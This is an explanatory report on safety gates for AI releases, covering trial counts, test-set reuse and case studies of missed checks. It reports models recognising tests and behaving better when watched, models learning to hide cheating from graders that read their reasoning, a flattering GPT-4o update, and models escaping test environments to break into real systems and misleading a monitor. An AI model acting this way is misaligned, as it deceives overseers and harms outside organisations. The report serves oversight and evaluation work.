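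It takes even more trials to tell whether a new model is worse than the old one. Suppose the old model gives harmful answers 2% of the time and the new one 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the company needs about 1,140 trials of each model, or about 900 if it tests only whether the new model is worse. Telling 0.2% from 0.4% takes about 11,700 trials of each model, although the rate of harmful answers has also doubled. A company could run that many trials with short questions that a program can grade, but probably not with tasks that take an AI agent several hours.

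### A third verdict

A gate with only two outcomes has to pass or block the model even when there are too few trials to tell which is right. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes a testing tool for AI agents with a third verdict, "inconclusive".

The tool runs the agent many times on a task and calculates a 95% confidence interval for its success rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the required rate, and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. Suppose the required rate is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of trials. After 50 trials the interval runs from about 79% to 96%, so the result is inconclusive. The result is still inconclusive after 100 trials, but after 200 the lower end is just above 85% and the agent passes.

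Under this rule, the developer has to show that the agent is good enough. If the limit were 1% harmful answers, 300 trials with no harmful answers would be inconclusive and the developer would need 381, because the tool's interval is slightly more conservative than the calculation above.

*AgentAssay* then combines the verdicts into a deployment decision:

- If every task passes and the tests cover enough of the agent's tools and behaviour, deploy.
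- If any task fails, block.
- If no task fails but at least one is inconclusive, or if coverage is too low, send the decision to a person.

If a pipeline treats an inconclusive result as only a warning, it will let an unproven agent through. A safety gate should hold the release until somebody has run more trials or accepted the risk.

The paper uses a different rule to compare a new version with an old one. It blocks the new version only if the drop in success rate is statistically significant and at least as large as a chosen minimum. When the true drop equals that minimum, chance makes the measured drop smaller about half the time. A test designed to catch 90% of such drops would therefore block only about 50% of them, send 40% to a person and pass 10%. The rule can't block more often than the measured drop reaches the minimum, so Bhardwaj's proof that it blocks the full 90% is mistaken.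 A company using this rule should set the minimum well below the smallest drop that would worry it.

### Can a company get the same evidence from fewer trials?

Bhardwaj estimates that a complex agent task can cost $5 to $15 to run. At that price, running each of 50 tasks 100 times would cost $25,000 to $75,000 for every new version.

A pipeline can save money by checking the evidence after each trial and stopping as soon as it is clear enough. Statisticians have used this method, called sequential testing, since the 1940s. In the *AgentAssay* experiments, it reduced the average number of trials from 100 to 22 and the cost by 78%.

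That saving is probably larger than most companies would get. The agents succeeded in every trial, so the test always stopped at the same early point. For an agent whose true success rate is exactly the required 90%, the paper's theory predicts a saving of only about half.

The paper also reports a saving of 100% from analysing stored records of earlier runs. This can reveal problems in a version already in use, but a new version has no earlier runs to analyse. The paper acknowledges that testing whether a new version is worse requires running it.

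A third technique compares patterns in how an agent works, such as which tools it uses and how many steps it takes. The paper reports that this detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time, while ordinary pass-or-fail testing detected none. But ordinary testing had no drop in success to find, because no agent failed a trial. The experiment also included no deliberately introduced faults, so the 86% doesn't show how many harmful changes the technique would catch. Bhardwaj plans experiments with such faults.

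For routine pipelines, the paper recommends at most 30 trials per task. This may be enough to notice a large drop in quality, but 30 trials without a harmful answer rule out only harmful-answer rates above about 9.5%.

### A working gate without error margins

The gate for a marketing assistant, described earlier, also had a middle category for human review, but a score's category depended on how far it fell below its target, not on how much evidence there was. The gate made no allowance for chance variation in the scores.

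Chance can have a large effect on whether a system passes. If a gate requires a 95% safety score on 50 tests, a system must pass at least 48. A system that handles 97% of such requests properly would fail the gate about 19% of the time, and one that handles 90% properly would pass it about 11% of the time.

The safety scores in Maiorano's study barely changed. The number of tests varied between runs, from 13 to 133, and runs with the same number of tests always had the same safety score. For example, all nine runs with 86 tests scored 97%, and all eight with 106 tests scored 96%. The builds may have been equally safe, or the tests may not have been sensitive to the engineers' changes. Removing the safety score from the gate would not have changed any of the 38 decisions. No build fell into the middle category, so the study provides no evidence on how well human review of borderline builds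 works.

Two people also rated the 60 answers that the AI judge had read, without seeing the gate's verdicts. One agreed with the gate only slightly more often than chance, and the other no more often than chance. Like the judge, they couldn't tell which answers the gate had rejected for being slow, which explains part of the disagreement. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat the gate's score as a measure of what people would find acceptable.

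### How reuse wears out a test set

When a model fails a gate, the developers may change it and run the same test again. They learn something about the test from each result, and after enough attempts they may have a model that does better on those questions but not on others. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because they keep the changes that passed.

Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, calculated how many more examples a test needs to allow for this. They start from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average is likely to stray from its true value:

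*n* = ln(1/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

Here *n* is the number of test examples, *ε* is the margin of error, and *δ* is the chance that the measured score is too high by more than that margin. For a margin of 0.02 (two percentage points) and 95% confidence, *n* is ln(20)/0.0008, or 3,745.

Now suppose the company tests ten models and tells the developers after each one whether it passed. The first model is fixed. The second can be either of two, depending on the first result. The third can be any of four, and so on. Over ten rounds there are 1,023 models that the developers might submit, and the test has to be accurate for all of them at once. The method therefore divides *δ* by 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024.

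| Use of the test set, with a margin of 0.02 and 95% confidence | Chance of error allowed per possible model | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| One model | *δ* | 3,745 |
| Ten models, results hidden from developers | *δ*/10 | 6,623 |
| Ten models, pass or fail reported each time | *δ*/2<sup>10</sup> | 12,409 |
| Ten models, new test set each time | *δ*/10 | 66,230 in total |

Each extra round of feedback adds about 870 examples, which is much cheaper than writing a whole new test set.

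These numbers are far larger than 300 because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every true rate, including those near 50%, where results vary most. Tests for rare harms need fewer examples, but reuse weakens them too. If the developers have had pass-or-fail feedback from the same 300 requests over ten rounds, 300 clean answers show only that the rate is below about 3.3%. The company would need about 990 requests to lower that bound to 1%.

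Renggli and colleagues also describe an arrangement that needs fewer test examples, in which the company replaces the test set as soon as a model passes. Until then, the developers learn only that every model so far has failed. Because only one history of results is possible, 6,623 examples are enough for up to ten attempts. This would suit major releases, where a pass normally ends the process.

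All these guarantees assume that developers see only "pass" or "fail". If they can read the questions or the exact scores, they can tailor the model far more closely to the test. *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* (2021) therefore recommends using a final test set only once, or hiding the result from the developer completely.

But engineers need details to fix a problem. In Maiorano's study, engineers used records of failed tests to guide their work and turned failures into new test questions. The software in the 2019 paper, ease.ml/ci, offers a compromise by counting how often the company has used a test set and prompting the company for a new one when the limit is reached. Developers can then study the old set. An AI company could similarly let its developers work with one set of dangerous requests while a separate team keeps another for the release gate.

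The researchers tried the method on eight successive versions of a program that recognises emotions in messages. The basic formula required 44,268 examples, but only 5,509 were available. These were enough because successive versions gave different answers at most 10% of the time, which made the comparison less noisy. The system chose the seventh version over the eighth, which was less accurate on the test data. This is one small trial, but it shows that a careful gate doesn't always need an impractical number of test examples.

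### What more trials cannot fix

A larger sample makes an evaluation more precise, but the evaluation may still measure the wrong thing. In 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o that had passed its tests before release.

Sometimes the tested system isn't quite the one named in the results. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded Claude Fable 5 falling back on a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, for roughly 8% of tasks. The combined score is a fair measure of what customers get, but it would be a poor measure of what Fable 5 could do for someone who got round the safeguards, even if testers ran the same tasks ten times as often.

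Graders can also share a blind spot. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique from June 2026, points out that many of the AI graders in Anthropic's assessment came from the same family as the model they graded. Their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Having people grade a random sample would help reveal this.

The hardest problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. Anthropic looked for this in Claude Mythos Preview with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. In automated behaviour tests, Anthropic found unspoken signs of recognition in about 29% of conversations. It found recognition in 7.6% of individual responses, and the model usually didn't mention it. In real coding sessions with staff, Anthropic found such signs in only seven of about 2,700 responses, so the model apparently distinguished tests from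 ordinary work to some extent.

Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of recognition in an earlier version of the model to see whether recognition affected its behaviour. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with people trying to misuse it. It still behaved better than the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. The normal test results were therefore probably somewhat too favourable, but recognition didn't account for most of the model's good behaviour.

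A company can't correct for a model recognising tests just by discarding 29% of its results, because recognition isn't spread evenly. Anthropic found that it was especially high in certain scenarios, including some where the model faced being shut down or had a lot of freedom in a high-stakes situation, so the results may be least reliable for the behaviour that matters most. If recognition were spread evenly, 300 clean answers would include about 213 from conversations that the model took to be real, and the upper limit on the rate of harmful answers would rise only from 1% to 1.4%.

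The problem has persisted. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did.

More realistic tests should help, and so should repeating the tests while suppressing the model's signs of recognizing them. Until those methods are reliable, a company should give bad results more weight than good ones. If a model gives harmful answers even when it may know it is being tested, the evaluation is good enough to block the release. If it gives no harmful answers, the company still needs other evidence, such as monitoring during a limited rollout, before it treats the model as safe.

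## Which AI safety checks were missed, and would a gate have caught them?

AI companies have published accounts of several safety checks that they missed, finished late or overruled. A gate could have prevented the problem in most of these cases. But in some, nobody had yet required the check, so a gate would have had nothing to enforce.

### Graders that could read a model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can show that a model is cheating or planning something harmful. OpenAI had a program monitor the reasoning of a model that was learning to fix code. The program was very good at flagging attempts to pass the tests without fixing the code.

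The method works only while the model has no reason to hide its plans. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and a grader, often another language model, scores each attempt. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader can read the model's reasoning and gives a low score whenever the model writes that it will cheat, the model may learn to leave out that sentence and cheat anyway. Its developers would then lose their warning.

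In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally broken its stated policy of keeping graders from seeing a model's reasoning. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that saw an early draft of the disclosure, reports in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that the error affected several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, graders with access to the reasoning scored 1.5% of the training attempts. OpenAI found the error after it built a system to detect such exposure automatically and ran it on past training runs.

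Anthropic had disclosed a larger exposure in April, in a risk update on Claude Mythos Preview. A technical error had given the scoring code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. The episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic had made similar mistakes before. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a separate error that affected less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's training samples, mostly near the end of training. With the earlier Claude Opus 4, the company seems to have been unclear about whether it wanted to avoid training against the chain of thought at all. The review praised OpenAI for apparently preventing this problem, but OpenAI's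 disclosure soon afterwards showed that even well-informed outsiders couldn't tell which company was doing the check properly.

### Did the exposure do any harm?

OpenAI gave two main reasons to think it had little effect. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores. A measure of how much a monitor can learn from the model's reasoning also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes the 13 evaluations behind this measure. As a further check, OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, but not of GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found no effect on the measure.

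Redwood Research concluded that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern caused by the error. The remaining concern is about rare behaviour. If the model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those, it would have marked down 15 in every million training attempts (the review gives 150, apparently a slip). That is too few to show up in either of OpenAI's measures, but training runs are so large that the model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal. Redwood estimates a roughly 3% chance that the error suppressed evidence of this kind.

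The conclusion also depends on trusting OpenAI. The company added important information after Redwood asked for it, but the reviewers say the evidence wouldn't convince a reader who assumed that OpenAI had reported selectively.

Anthropic doesn't know whether its error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but it considers some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets plausible. However, Anthropic relied little on readable reasoning to argue that the model was safe enough, and wrote in its risk update that monitoring a model's reasoning is not a reliable way to detect attempted harm in general. Redwood Research therefore doesn't treat the errors as typical of Anthropic's safety work. The error is less serious because Anthropic relied so little on readable reasoning, which may also explain why the company had no dependable check for it.

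### A test that might take two weeks to build

At both companies, the first of the four conditions failed, because before training began, nothing reliably triggered a check of what the graders could see. Anthropic did examine its training environments (the tasks and scoring code that a model learns from) before using them, but it was looking for other faults, such as tasks that rewarded cheating.

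Redwood Research proposes an automatic test:

1. Take a random sample of attempts from an environment.
2. Alter the reasoning in each one and leave everything else the same.
3. Score the original and the altered version.
4. If the scores differ by more than they do when the grader scores the same attempt twice, the reasoning is affecting the reward.

The reviewers estimate that Anthropic could have noticed the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 with a few person-hours of work, and that a process to catch most faulty environments before training would have taken "a couple person-weeks". They admit that they are speculating about how Anthropic works, so the work could have taken several times as long. Even then, it would have cost little compared with training a leading model.

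A person could also read 100 random examples of what the graders received. If 8% of examples contain the reasoning, a sample of 100 is almost certain to include at least one. At OpenAI's rate of 1.5%, the chance of finding one is 78%. For the earlier Opus 4.6 error, the chance is at most 1%, so a company would need automation to find errors that rare.

Redwood's test can miss a grader that sees the reasoning but rarely changes its score because of it. A company could catch this case by inserting a random string into the reasoning and searching for it in everything the grader receives.

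Either test would work well as a hard gate when an environment is added to a training run. A program can do the whole check, and a false block delays only one environment. A reminder would be weaker, because many teams build environments and each would have to act on it. OpenAI's scan of past runs found the problem only after the models had been trained, but the company could run the same system as a gate before training starts.

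Anthropic has since built something close to this gate. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by spring 2026 the company was creating training environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month, and during that time it flagged more than 10% of them for various faults. Environments now have to follow an agreed specification, which includes technical measures against exposing the reasoning. Each repaired environment also needed a new certification before being used in another training run.

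But human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the automated flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. Such flaws matter because when the company deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, the model attacked other systems in simulations to complete its tasks.

Even a perfect gate wouldn't guarantee that a model's reasoning is informative. Redwood Research points out that new models may learn uninformative reasoning from older models' outputs, and that rewarding only the final answer can also change the reasoning. Either effect could matter more than OpenAI's accident.

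### A flattering model that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI ran its usual checks on an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the results generally looked good. The company finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

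According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the training signal that had kept flattery under control.

OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its release process didn't include a test for it. The tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version, perhaps because it flattered them. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI released the model because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

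OpenAI's existing tests didn't detect the update's sycophancy, and OpenAI then didn't act on the one warning it had. A gate that enforced those tests would have let the update through. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests, which should help catch flattery but not problems that nobody has thought to test for.

The testers' unease was more useful because it didn't depend on anyone predicting the fault. A gate could have held the update until somebody had investigated their objection. OpenAI now says it will block releases over such judgements even when the measurements look good. This could delay many harmless updates if testers often have vague doubts, so the company should record how often those doubts are justified.

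### Evaluations that finished three days late

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy required evaluations every three months. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2024) disclosed that the company had completed one set three days late. Anthropic said that its teams had used the time to improve the tests and that the delay posed minimal risk. The new policy extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed evaluations.

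A reminder might have prevented the delay if the team had lost track of the date. If the team knew the deadline and preferred to improve the tests, a reminder would have changed nothing, and a hard gate might have led to worse tests. An overridable gate would have been better, because someone could have approved a three-day extension in advance and recorded the reason.

Software would also have needed a clearer rule. Anthropic (2026) calls the old definition of the interval ambiguous. A commenter on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* understood the old deadline as the date by which evaluations had to end, and the new one as the date by which they had to start.

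The same compliance review found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as asking it to reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. This could matter more than the three-day delay, because without these techniques a model can seem less capable than it is. Anthropic judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low. A gate that checked only the completion date would have passed these evaluations. To catch the omission, it would have had to check the test settings against a list of required techniques.

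### Changes to Grok's instructions

In February 2025, users of xAI's chatbot Grok noticed that its system prompt now told it to ignore sources that said xAI founder Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, another xAI founder, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone to confirm it. The company reversed the change after users complained. VentureBeat quotes a former xAI engineer who asked whether people could really change the prompt without a review.

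On 14 May, Grok started mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball and video games (Newsday, 2025). In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that somebody had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning. The company promised further measures to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. It also set up round-the-clock monitoring and began publishing its prompts on GitHub.

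Here the missing step was the review itself. A reminder could have helped in February if the employee hadn't thought to ask. It probably wouldn't have helped in May, when someone bypassed an existing process. A hard gate would suit both cases, because the system that runs Grok could reject any system prompt that a second person hadn't approved. Reviewing a few lines of text takes minutes, so the delay would be small.

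The gate would have to apply to everyone. xAI didn't explain in its statement how the employee avoided the review, but the employee may have used an exemption for administrators, which GitHub's branch rules include by default. Publishing the prompts is a useful backup, since users caught the February change by reading them. But it lets people object only after a change is made, and it works only if the published prompt is the one Grok uses.

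### A limit that didn't stop a release

The risk framework that xAI (2025) published on 20 August requires a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a model the company was releasing.

xAI explained that the model was for coding and that it didn't expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, so the result didn't "currently pose serious concerns". It added that the high rate might partly come from safety training that had taught the model to answer any question without clear harmful intent. But the same document acknowledges that people can use the model for general chat.

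*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that the framework states the limit without an exception for coding models. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, adds that the risk of losing control of an AI system is arguably greater when a model can act on its own, as coding models do. A different honesty test may be justified for coding models, but xAI should have made that case in the framework before it saw the model's score.

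The first three conditions held, since xAI ran the required test and the test found a problem, but the company released the model anyway. A simple program could have compared the 71.9% result with the 50% limit and stopped the release, and chance could hardly explain so large a gap. But xAI would have written that program. If it had always meant to exclude coding models, its engineers would have built in the exclusion and the model would have passed. Even then, the gate would have been useful because it would have forced the company to put the exclusion in writing before the test.

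Gallagher reports that a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, which he or she calls an honesty rate but apparently means as a dishonesty rate. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) shows that the company was using a modified version of MASK by April 2026. The modified test may be better, but 50% on it may not mean the same as 50% on the old one, so any gate would need a newly justified limit.

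Gallagher, who writes about the findings of a group that tracks companies' safety commitments, describes two other disputes about what a rule covers. In one, critics said OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment for GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, because OpenAI had classified the model as highly capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work independently for long periods. A gate can't settle a disagreement about what rule it should enforce.

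The other dispute is better suited to software. Google updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3 that month, and the new version scored more than twice as high as Gemini 3 Pro on a reasoning test. When asked about new risk evaluations, Google first said that the older model's evaluations applied, and later said that it had run additional ones. A gate that tied each result to a model's hash would have shown which version each evaluation covered.

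### Security tests with an open internet connection

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. In response, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models had also broken into real organisations' systems.

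In these tests, a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments. In the most elaborate case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site that programmers use, and 15 real systems installed it. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 took login details from a real company that shared a name with its fictional target.

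The review found three incidents, the earliest from April. In August, Anthropic found a fourth, which had happened more than six months earlier, in January. It was in a set of records that Anthropic's first search, though large, had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

Nobody had required a check before each test that the environment was sealed. Anthropic says that carefully checking the internet connections beforehand would have helped, as would monitoring the tests as they ran. Using the internet test described earlier as a gate would very likely have caught the problem, because the models could get online without breaking through any barrier.

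The gate would also have to cover tests that partners run. For now, Anthropic has asked partners to commit to verifying the isolation before every evaluation. They should also let the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that the task can be solved, since models often look for other routes when it can't be.

The same gate would not have stopped OpenAI's incident. The environment was properly sealed, so a simple connection test would have passed, but OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown flaw. The gate also would not have helped in an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions.

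The models' behaviour was a second failure. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. By September, it had concluded that the models were reckless and tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real. Its pre-release tests had not detected misalignment this severe. A connection gate would have protected the organisations that the models attacked, but it would not have revealed this weakness.

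Anthropic has now added tests for it. In a simulation based on the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. A release gate could use this test, but somebody would have to decide what rate is acceptable. One of Anthropic's new monitors would still have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

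### What would have been enough in each case

| Case | Condition that failed | Would a prompt or a gate have sufficed? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic: graders saw the reasoning | Nothing reliably triggered a check | A gate, once someone had built the test |
| OpenAI: flattering GPT-4o update | No test detected the flattery, and the company overruled its testers' doubts | Neither, with the tests that existed |
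| Anthropic: evaluations three days late | The check ran late | A prompt, if the team had lost track of the date |
| Anthropic: evaluations without standard techniques | The check didn't run in full | A gate that examined the test settings |
| xAI: changes to Grok's prompt | Nobody ran the review | A hard gate |
| xAI: dishonesty above the limit | The company didn't act on the result | A gate, unless xAI had exempted coding models |
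| Anthropic: security tests connected to the internet | Nothing triggered a check of the connection | A gate |
| Anthropic: reckless behaviour in those tests | Earlier tests didn't detect it | Neither |

These cases are not a representative sample, so the table can't show what share of missed checks a gate would prevent. Users could see xAI's mistakes, but most of the others are public only because a company chose to disclose them. Anthropic appears often partly because it publishes a lot about its own errors. Companies that never looked for such mistakes would have had none to report. OpenAI found the exposed reasoning only after building a tool to look for it, and Anthropic searched its security tests only after OpenAI's disclosure.

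## Who may override a gate, and how is it kept working?

A simple gate could have stopped xAI from releasing a model that exceeded its own dishonesty limit, but only if the people who wanted the release couldn't override it. Yet a gate that nobody can override will eventually delay something harmless or urgent, so a company has to decide in advance who can make exceptions. It also has to keep testing the gate, because gates can stop working without anyone noticing.

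### Five rules for exceptions

The strictest rule allows no override, so staff can proceed only by meeting the condition or getting the rule changed. This suits a condition such as "an evaluation result exists", because the engineer can meet it by running the evaluation. The rule is much less suitable for a gate that is often wrong, because staff will look for a way around it, as nurses did when wristbands wouldn't scan.

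A company can instead let engineers override the gate themselves if they give a reason. This adds almost no work and helps anyone who forgot the evaluation. But it leaves the decision to the person who wants to proceed, and clinical trials found little clear benefit from asking for a reason.

Requiring a colleague's approval prevents one person from acting alone, as an xAI employee did with Grok's prompt. A colleague understands the work and can usually respond quickly. However, colleagues on the same team share a deadline and may need favours from each other later, which can make it hard to refuse.

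An independent approver, such as a safety reviewer whose manager isn't responsible for the release, has less reason to approve an override. But the company has to pay the reviewer's salary, and staff have to wait for the reviewer's decision.

An emergency override lets a change through at once and sends it to an independent reviewer afterwards. It suits an urgent repair to a live model's filters, if the system automatically reverses any change the reviewer hasn't approved within, say, 24 hours. It doesn't work for publishing a model's weights, because the company can't take them back.

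### What happens to 200 blocks a month

Suppose a gate blocks 200 changes a month, of which 180 (90%) are false blocks and 20 have real problems. Suppose also that examining a block properly takes half an hour and always leads to the right decision, and that people approve whatever they don't examine. The table uses invented figures for how many blocks people examine under each rule.

| Rule | Blocks that someone examines | Real problems let through | Wait for acceptable changes | Time spent examining |
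|---|---|---|---|---|
| No override | None | 0 of 20 | Until someone corrects the rule | None |
| Engineer gives a reason | 20% | 16 of 20 | Minutes | 20 hours |
| Colleague approves | 40% | 12 of 20 | Hours | 40 hours |
| Independent reviewer approves | 90% | 2 of 20 | About a day | 90 hours |
| Emergency passage for everything | 90%, afterwards | 20 at first, 2 after review | None | 90 hours |

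After a few weeks of false blocks, engineers are likely to start typing "false positive" out of habit, and their colleagues are likely to approve requests from people they trust. This is hard to detect because someone who approves everything without reading it is right 90% of the time. A manager should therefore measure what share of real problems people let through, rather than what share of their decisions were correct.

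An independent reviewer also achieves little without enough time. A reviewer with only 30 hours a month can examine 60 of the 200 blocks and will let through about 14 of the 20 real problems, which is nearly as bad as letting engineers override the gate themselves.

Now suppose the company improves the rule so that it causes 20 false blocks a month instead of 180. The same reviewer could examine all 40 remaining blocks in 20 hours and would wrongly override none of them. Reducing false blocks can therefore help more than finding a stricter approver.

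Letting changes through the gate in an emergency needs a limit for a similar reason. If staff do this for five changes a month, and those changes are no riskier than the rest, a real problem will get through before review about once every two months. If anyone can call a deadline an emergency, all 20 could get through every month.

### When leaders overrule safety advisers

The most important overrides may be decisions that company leaders make outside any software. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's leadership can reject the recommendations of its internal Safety Advisory Group, and a board committee oversees these decisions.

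The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine AI companies, urges OpenAI to remove this power. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, also finds it unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

The argument for removing executives' power to overrule safety advisers is that executives are under the most pressure to release a model. With that power, the people who most need to be restrained by the safety review can override it. Advisers who expect to be overruled may also soften their recommendations.

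But there are reasonable arguments for letting executives overrule their advisers. Advisers can be wrong, and they may focus on the dangers of releasing a model and underestimate the dangers of delay, such as leaving a security flaw open. Someone also has to answer for the decision. A board can dismiss a chief executive who ignores a warning, but when a committee decides, it can be hard to tell who is responsible. If advisers had an absolute veto, executives might also appoint more agreeable ones.

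Executives can also use their authority to be stricter. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was holding back many research tasks related to cybersecurity or its Astra model until they met a tougher security standard. Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, said staff would be unable to proceed for "as long as it takes", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

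A sensible compromise would let any senior executive stop a release alone. Overruling the advisers' objection would require a written reason, a named decision-maker and the consent of a body that doesn't report to the chief executive. OpenAI may already have such a body. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the agreements behind OpenAI's restructuring let a committee of its nonprofit parent oversee safety decisions and require the for-profit company to reduce risks. This is still weaker than requiring consent in advance, because a release can go ahead unless the committee intervenes.

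### A company can rewrite its own rules

Even if OpenAI removed its leadership's override, the company could still change the policy. A hard gate stops an engineer, but it only enforces a rule, and whoever controls the company can order someone to change it.

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, if a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, the company must halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached this level, and said it was rewriting the framework.

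That rewrite may make the rules stricter. OpenAI described it as part of a general tightening, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of its new monitoring at about 20%. But an earlier rewrite, in April 2025, loosened a rule. OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium risk"; after the rewrite, it would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025). The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

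Companies need to be able to change their rules, because tests become outdated and thresholds turn out to be badly worded. The danger is greatest when a company changes a rule to let a particular model through. The company could reduce this danger by publishing each change before it takes effect and by judging any model already under evaluation by the stricter of the old and new rules. Only someone outside the company, such as a regulator or a court, could make it follow these practices.

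### How alerts stop working unnoticed

Gates can also weaken without anyone deciding to weaken them. The best evidence comes from hospital alerts, which use similar rules.

Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had an alert that told doctors to check the thyroid function of patients who had taken the heart drug amiodarone for at least a year. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) reports that the fault lasted until February 2013, when one of the researchers happened to demonstrate the alert and it didn't appear. Patients already taking the drug had kept the old code, so the number of alerts had fallen only gradually. The researchers estimate that about 9,800 alerts were missing, or 29% of the expected total.

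They then plotted how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts had appeared. A reminder to test two-year-olds for lead, which Massachusetts law requires, had failed for 850 days. Somebody had apparently added conditions about sex and smoking by mistake and left them blank, so no child could meet them. The staff's record of rule changes didn't mention the edit, and the automatic record was faulty, so the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find the cause.

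When a software upgrade caused the opposite problem, producing about 1.2 million alerts instead of the expected 380,000, users complained immediately. One alert suggested a mammogram for a two-month-old boy.

*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, by Wright, Ai and colleagues, later collected 68 malfunctions from 14 American healthcare sites. In 33 cases an alert appeared when it shouldn't have, and in 18 it failed to appear when it should have. Missing alerts are probably undercounted, because users reported 37 of the 68 malfunctions and people rarely notice a message they didn't get.

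A safety gate would have the same problem. An engineer will complain if the gate blocks an acceptable model, but probably won't notice if it passes an untested one. If the company fixes only the faults that staff complain about, most fixes will make the gate more lenient.

The amiodarone fault also has a close equivalent in AI development. Suppose a rule requires a cybersecurity evaluation for every model labelled "frontier", and a team starts using a different label. The rule would no longer require the evaluation for that team's models, and nobody would see an error. The rule should therefore block any model with an unrecognised label.

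### Planting faults to test the gate

Planting known faults can reveal a silent failure before it causes harm. Thousands of American hospitals do this each year with a test run by the Leapfrog Group, which assesses hospital safety. Staff enter 10 to 14 fictitious patients into the hospital's live system, order medicines that would be unsafe for them and record which orders produce a warning. Each hospital gets a slightly different set of orders so that staff can't prepare for them in advance.

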